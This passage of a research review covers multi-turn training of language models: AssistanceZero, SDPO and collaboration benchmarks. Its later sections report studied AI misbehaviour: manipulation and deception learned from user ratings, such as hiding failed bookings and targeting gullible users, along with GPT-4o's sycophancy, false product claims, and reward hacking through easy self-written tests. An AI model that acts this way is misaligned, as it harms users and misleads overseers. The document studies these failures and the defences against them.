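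Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible moves before choosing one. One neural network proposes the assistant's actions, estimates future reward, predicts which block belongs at each location and predicts what the person will do next. A search then tries out sequences of actions, using the predicted person as the partner and averaging the reward over possible goals:

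$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R)=\sum_\theta R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\;\hat p(\theta\mid h)$$

where $\hat p(\theta\mid h)$ is the probability that the network gives to goal $\theta$ after history $h$. If the assistant is 60% sure that a wall should be stone, placing a stone block is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Waiting for the person to place the first block may be worth more, because the assistant can then build the rest of the wall with confidence. This is the same trade-off as asking a clarifying question, except that the players in this game can't talk.

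With the same simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions the builder spent placing and breaking blocks from 200 to 158. The finished assistant did just as well without the search, so the search mattered mainly during training.

The way the person was modelled also affected how good the assistants were. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses. Simulated builders that maximised reward worked much faster than real people, while those that only imitated the recordings were too slow. Builders that combined imitation with planning worked at about the human pace and generally produced the best assistants.

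#### People and their assistants

Sixteen people then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human player, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. When it had built something wrong and a participant broke one or two of the blocks, it removed the others.

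This is good evidence that an assistant can learn to repair its mistakes from a reward for the shared result. But the study did not include an assistant trained with RLHF. The imitation-trained assistant used for comparison had first learned to predict a simulated builder and then copied one expert's play from nine sessions, which is little data for such a complex task. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF would have required someone to compare single actions, and more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements. Nobody can say whether stepping left is better than stepping up without knowing what the assistant will do next. This example illustrates the critics' point, but the study did not test it.

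#### What language models would need

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to apply the approach to language models but did not try it. Messages would replace block placements. The developer would need a large set of tasks to serve as hidden goals, and a model of the person, perhaps a language model fine-tuned on real chats. Another model, given the task, would judge at the end whether the conversation had achieved it. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge.

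CollabLLM's training already has much of this, including a simulated user with a hidden goal, but it lacks an explicit estimate of what the user might want and a search that uses that estimate. In Minecraft, the network can give a probability for each of ten block types at each location, but nobody can list the possible goals behind "help me write a speech" in the same way. A search would also rely on the model of the person at every step, so it could exploit any unrealistic behaviour, such as a simulated customer's habit of volunteering details that real people leave out.

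### Comparing segments of social dialogue

A less ambitious change keeps DPO but compares several turns at once. In *SDPO*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations in which each character has a private goal. In one, Isabelle wants to persuade Amara to go camping for the weekend, but Amara wants to stay in the city. GPT-4o scores from 0 to 10 how far each character achieved its goal, and from −5 to 5 how their relationship changed.

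When a conversation goes badly, GPT-4o finds the turn where the trained model went wrong. The model replays the conversation five times from just before that turn, and the best replay is kept if it beats the original. GPT-4o then picks out the stretch that made the difference, and training compares it with a stretch of the same length from the failed conversation. If $e$ is the turn with the error and $k$ is the number of turns in each stretch, the loss is

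$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\sum_{t=e}^{e+k-1}\big(s_\theta(h^w_t,y^w_t)-s_\theta(h^l_t,y^l_t)\big)\right)\right]$$

with $s_\theta$ as in the DPO loss and $w$ and $l$ marking the better and worse conversations. With $k=1$, this is ordinary DPO. Because the two stretches are equally long, the normalising constants cancel. When Kong and colleagues paired three losing turns with one winning turn, the trained model could no longer hold a normal conversation.

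The table gives the goal scores of Llama 3.1 8B with three different partners. All versions first imitated conversations by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Further training | Partner: a copy of itself | Partner: GPT-4o | Partner: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.81 | 7.53 | 7.18 |
| Ordinary DPO, one turn | 7.95 | 7.80 | 7.32 |
| DPO on whole conversations | 8.29 | 8.02 | 7.38 |
| SDPO, selected segments | 8.56 | 8.13 | 7.53 |

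The ordinary DPO here also used labels based on how the conversation turned out, since the preferred reply came from the better replay. Its only disadvantage was that its loss covered a single turn. Extending the loss to three turns, a fixed length rather than one chosen by GPT-4o, raised the model's score from 7.95 to 8.40 when its partner was a copy of itself and from 7.80 to 8.10 when its partner was GPT-4o. Five turns did no better than three. This is one of the cleaner demonstrations that applying the loss to more than one turn can help even when the labels already reflect the conversation's outcome.

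But the gains were modest, and smaller with partners without the same training. GPT-4o located the errors, chose the segments, played one of the partners and awarded the scores. Picking the best of five replays also favours those in which the partner happened to be agreeable. A high goal score doesn't always mean good coordination, because persuading Amara to go camping serves Isabelle's goal but not Amara's. However, relationship scores rose along with goal scores when the partner was GPT-4o or a copy of the model, so the model probably wasn't just becoming pushier.

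Training on comparisons of longer stretches of dialogue can also make a model worse. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026), a study of small models that play dialogue games, tried DPO on whole dialogues and accepted any successful transcript as the preferred one. The model began to write chatty introductions before its moves, which broke the rules of Wordle, Codenames and other games. Whole-dialogue DPO rewards everything in a successful dialogue, including any bad habits.

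### Strong alone, weaker together

Across recent tests, models that do well alone often do much worse in teams. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents each add a feature to the same program, and the features may conflict. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about 50% below the rate for one agent that built both features.

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests the ability to work with a partner separately from the ability to combine scattered information. When one model had to solve a maze from two incomplete maps, about a third of the models did significantly worse than with a single map. When two copies of a model had to solve it together, nearly all did worse than alone. In its opening messages, o3, one of the stronger models, defined its terms more carefully than GPT-4.1 mini did, and signs of such care were significantly linked to success.

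A model's score also depends on its partner. *GPTNT* (2026) uses a bomb-disposal game in which a "defuser" must cooperate with an "expert". Claude Sonnet, as the defuser, scored 39.1% with a copy of itself as the expert and 40.9% with Gemini, but only 20.9–32.7% with the other models. Self-play scores can therefore be poor predictors of how well a model will work with a different model.

Copies of a model don't necessarily correct each other's mistakes. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), models had to predict from a transcript what a teammate would do. Copies of Claude Opus misread the same teammate together 9.0% of the time, far more often than if their errors had been independent. Four different Claude models, which were less accurate on average, did so 7.5% of the time. Most of the overlap arose because some teammates were harder to read.

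In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), three "directors" each saw one side of a Lego structure and instructed a builder who could see none of the sides. The table shows how many percentage points of the structure the models added in 20 turns.

| Arrangement | Progress |
|---|---|
| One builder with all three views | 62–64 points |
| Builder and directors, all with all three views | 10–16 points |
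| Builder and directors, each director with one view | 6–8 points |

The need to communicate may explain only part of the drop between the first two rows, because the lone builder also received three legal moves based on the finished structure at every turn. The team's builder had a weaker aid, a tool for estimating how useful each director's instruction would be. Without that tool, teams with private views made even less progress.

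#### Whether preference tuning is to blame

These tests compare finished models, so the poor teamwork could come from pretraining, demonstrations, preference tuning or the software that connects the agents. VanderHoeven and colleagues, however, trained some of their directors, and their result is some evidence against the critics' view. They fine-tuned an open Qwen model with SFT, DPO and IPO on data in which the preferred instruction was the one the builder had acted on. The trained directors' instructions led to fewer failed moves and more correct ones than the original model's, although a correct move is only a small step towards a finished structure. As with the card puzzle, preference tuning helped when the preferences reflected what a partner could use.

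*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the stage of training responsible. It compares three released versions from each of seven open model families: the pretrained model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after further training with preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played social dilemmas for 200 rounds. In one game, each player could keep a unit or contribute it to a pool that grows and is then shared equally.

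The effect of post-training appeared when the players could see more of the past. Increasing the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation, averaged over six games, by 1.2 percentage points in the pretrained models, 8.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.9 after the final stage. Most of the change therefore came from training on demonstrations. The final stage added 2.8 points, and the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

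The comparison between single decisions and repeated play is more suggestive. In the pool game, models from the final stage contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the supervised models when they made a single decision, but 0.8 points less often over repeated rounds. In a game where one volunteer was enough to benefit everyone, they volunteered 2.7 points more often in a single decision but 7.3 points less often over repeated rounds. The difference shifted in this direction in all seven families, which a test of single decisions would have missed. But the results for the pool game varied widely between families, and the final stage wasn't always preference tuning. One family was a mathematics model trained with reinforcement learning.

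Lower cooperation isn't necessarily a loss of skill, either. In a game where players pay to help others, the pretrained models cooperated 53–54% of the time whatever the cost and benefit, which is close to random choice between two options. After post-training, models cooperated far less. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the pretrained Llama 3 8B had a stronger tendency to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma than the instruction-tuned version. Post-trained models may cooperate less partly because they better understand the payoffs, which favour defection in any single round.

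None of these studies shows that single-turn preference tuning causes poor teamwork. To test that, researchers could train two copies of one supervised model on the same tasks with the same partners, one on preferences between single messages and the other on the team's results. They would then have to test both copies with people and with models that neither copy had encountered in training.

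## Side effects of rewarding whole conversations

A reward that covers the rest of a conversation depends on what the user writes next, which a model can change by influencing the user as well as by helping. A reply may have a high Q-value because it leads to a better answer or because it makes the user easier to please.

Suppose a user shares his plan to open a café, asks for an opinion, and then asks for a budget. He rates each reply out of 10.

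| First reply | Rating of the first reply | Rating of the budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Flattery | 6 | 9 | 15 |

The budget is identical in both conversations, but the flattered user is in a better mood when he reads it. Training on the total of the ratings therefore favours flattery, even though training on the first rating alone favours honesty.

A good clarifying question gets credit in the same way. If the model first asked where the café would be, the user might give the question a 4 and the resulting budget a 10, for a total of 14. Nobody could tell from the totals that the question improved the budget while the flattery changed only the person rating it.

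Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem mathematically by letting a person's preferences change during the interaction. If each step counts as the person judges it at the time, the total reward is

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is the system's action, and $\theta_t$ stands for the person's wants, beliefs and emotions at step $t$. The system's actions can change $\theta$, so it can raise the total by making the person more generous. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him the first one costs the system 100 points. It also turns him into a believer, who values each later one at 100. The strategy pays off from the third step, so a system that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone.

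A longer horizon can also remove a bad incentive. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so it is the best choice only for a system that ignores the later loss. Likewise, if the café owner's ratings continued until the café failed, flattery might score worse than honesty. A two-turn horizon rewards the system for his good mood but ends before the consequences. However, Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

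### Training on simulated users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn such influence. They had Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, talk to simulated users who rated its replies from 1 to 10. They ranked conversations by their average rating, then used the top sixteenth as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. They trained the model on these examples with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each reply, and repeated the process with new conversations.

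| Setting | Length in turns, as the study counts them | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | To encourage gambling, drug use or theft when the user wanted approval |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking tickets | 2 | To hide that the booking had failed, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |

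The last setting works like the café example. Users who took the risk had a good experience and rated the later replies higher. Williams and colleagues admit this is unrealistic. In the booking setting, the user couldn't see the error message, so a false report of success earned a good rating.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings, two of which had only one turn, so this kind of harm does not require a long horizon. The team also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. The claim that longer horizons make manipulation worse is still supported mainly by theory.

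However, a second turn did help the model choose whom to manipulate. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users, whose profiles described them as gullible, and gave the others appropriate advice. In another version, the two kinds of user were hard to distinguish by their first message, and the model struggled to tell them apart in one turn but had no trouble in two. When the first messages were identical, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. Learning about a user before answering is a large part of interactive skill, and here the model used it to find people it could exploit.

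The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures but learned to steer users away from booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments can't show how common such users are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence from real users. Conversations flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

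### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

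OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Neither account includes measurements that separate these causes, so the short horizon is a plausible but unestablished explanation.

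OpenAI's tests also relied on users' first impressions. People in a small trial liked the update, while some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

Meta saw similar side effects from a reward for single replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji from users of Meta's chatbot. Giving this reward a large weight increased hearts by 28% in a live test, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. People often use a heart to end a chat warmly, and the model learned to write lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" whether or not the conversation had been good.

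After withdrawing its update, OpenAI planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when users come to regret the flattery, but it could make the flattery worse when users, like Bob, come to want more of it.

### Success, satisfaction and continued use

A reward for a whole conversation can have very different targets. If a user asks for a flight, task success means that the flight is booked. Satisfaction at the end means that the user leaves the chat pleased, which will also happen if the model falsely says it booked the flight. Continued use means that the user comes back, which can happen because the booking failed.

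Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured the difference between success and satisfaction. They used simulated customers to train two versions of Llama 3 8B to advise shoppers. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had made a choice and seen some of its simulated consequences. They then gave 200 people a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had each person consult one of the two models before deciding whether to buy.

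| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the purchase met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The models received almost the same immediate ratings, although one model's customers did much worse. In a simulated example, the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. A rating at the end of the conversation, instead of after each reply, would not have exposed the false claim, because the customer still believed it.

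Continued use is an even worse measure of benefit to the user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. This is only a correlation, but a model rewarded for longer conversations could easily learn to produce or encourage such messages. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) acknowledges that simulated engagement rewards could be used to optimise for addictive behaviour.

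Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, has tested continued use as one of several targets. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how users would respond to each reply, including whether they would gain an insight, agree with the chatbot or return within a few days. They used different combinations of these predictions to choose replies in simulated conversations. A second model then estimated how many users would come back.

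| What the chosen replies aimed for | Change in predicted returns | Change in length of users' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Return visits alone | +0.78 points | +0.36 words |
| User agreement alone | +1.47 points | −2.40 words |
| 26 behaviours combined | +1.54 points | −0.31 words |
| 39 behaviours combined | +1.98 points | −2.12 words |

Aiming for agreement alone achieved 95% of the gain from the 26 behaviours. Users also expressed less distress, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to users disclosing less rather than to an improvement. They chose the 26-behaviour version over the one with the highest predicted returns, so avoiding this side effect meant giving up some predicted use.

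In a live test with about 6,700 users in each group, a chatbot trained on the 26 behaviours raised next-day returns by 2.15 percentage points and returns after seven days by 2.60. Users also expressed more insight and agreement. The company didn't measure symptoms, so the test can't show whether people got better. The company argues, reasonably, that people must return to benefit from the chatbot, but someone who has recovered may also stop using it.

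### Needless questions and possible defences

A model can also learn to waste the user's time. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant sometimes responded to a failed booking by asking for more information, as if nothing had gone wrong. The counselling model described earlier asked many questions because its reward model gave them higher scores. Rewarding continued use further encourages questions, since each one invites another message.

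Penalizing extra turns, or length as CollabLLM does, discourages such questions. The penalty does not affect flattery that takes no extra turns, as in the café example, and if it is too high, the model goes back to guessing instead of asking.

Another defence is to score the outcome against the user's original goal, so the model gains nothing by persuading the user to want something easier. This works for a booking or a program with a clear specification. But Carroll and colleagues point out that such scoring can lock people into their first preferences. Someone who begins therapy by defending an unhealthy habit may need to change his mind, and a chatbot scored against his original view would be rewarded for encouraging the habit. Honest advice that persuaded the café owner to drop a hopeless plan would also count as a failure if his original goal was to open the café.

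Delayed judgement, which Liang and colleagues tested, protects better against false beliefs than against changes in what a person wants. A shopper who learns that the television lacks 8K resolution can correct his rating. Bob, whose wants the model has changed, would look back as a believer and approve. The shopping study didn't test this harder case, because the requirements were fixed and the facts were easy to check.

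Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. One of their proposals permits influence only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no AI system. In several of their examples, the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing.

### Keeping the horizon short on purpose

Some researchers would rather keep the training objective short-sighted and have people supply the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training each action only on

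$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In conversation, the overseer could approve a clarifying question because it seems likely to help. The model would gain nothing from a first reply that secretly made the user more generous at the second, unless the overseer also thought that reply was a good idea.

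In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for writing correct tests and for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but very easy tests, because these made the second reward easier to get. When the reward for the program no longer counted towards the tests, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests. The supervision was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from rewarding each step separately.

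This is close to ordinary RLHF with annotators who think ahead, as Knox and colleagues suggest they already do. It has the same weakness, because the overseer must guess what will follow. It also cannot prevent flattery that is rewarded within a single reply, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A short horizon would not have stopped the harm from GPT-4o's update or in the one-turn settings of Williams and colleagues' study.

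Replacing the overseer's guess with a simulation would make the estimate more accurate but lose much of the protection against multi-step reward hacking. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a frozen model played out the rest of each episode, and the result was the approval score. The trained model learned to exploit the frozen model's reactions, and multi-step reward hacking returned. CollabLLM runs the same risk because it uses simulated continuations, even though it optimises only one reply at a time.

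Farquhar and colleagues therefore favour foresight, while Liang and colleagues favour hindsight because a model can mislead people about what will happen. The shopping study is strong evidence against relying on the foresight of a customer the model has just advised, but weaker evidence against relying on that of an overseer who is outside the conversation and can check the product's specifications.

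A deliberately short horizon also has a drawback, because the model can't learn a useful strategy if the overseer fails to foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues expect their method to matter for systems far more capable than people. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.
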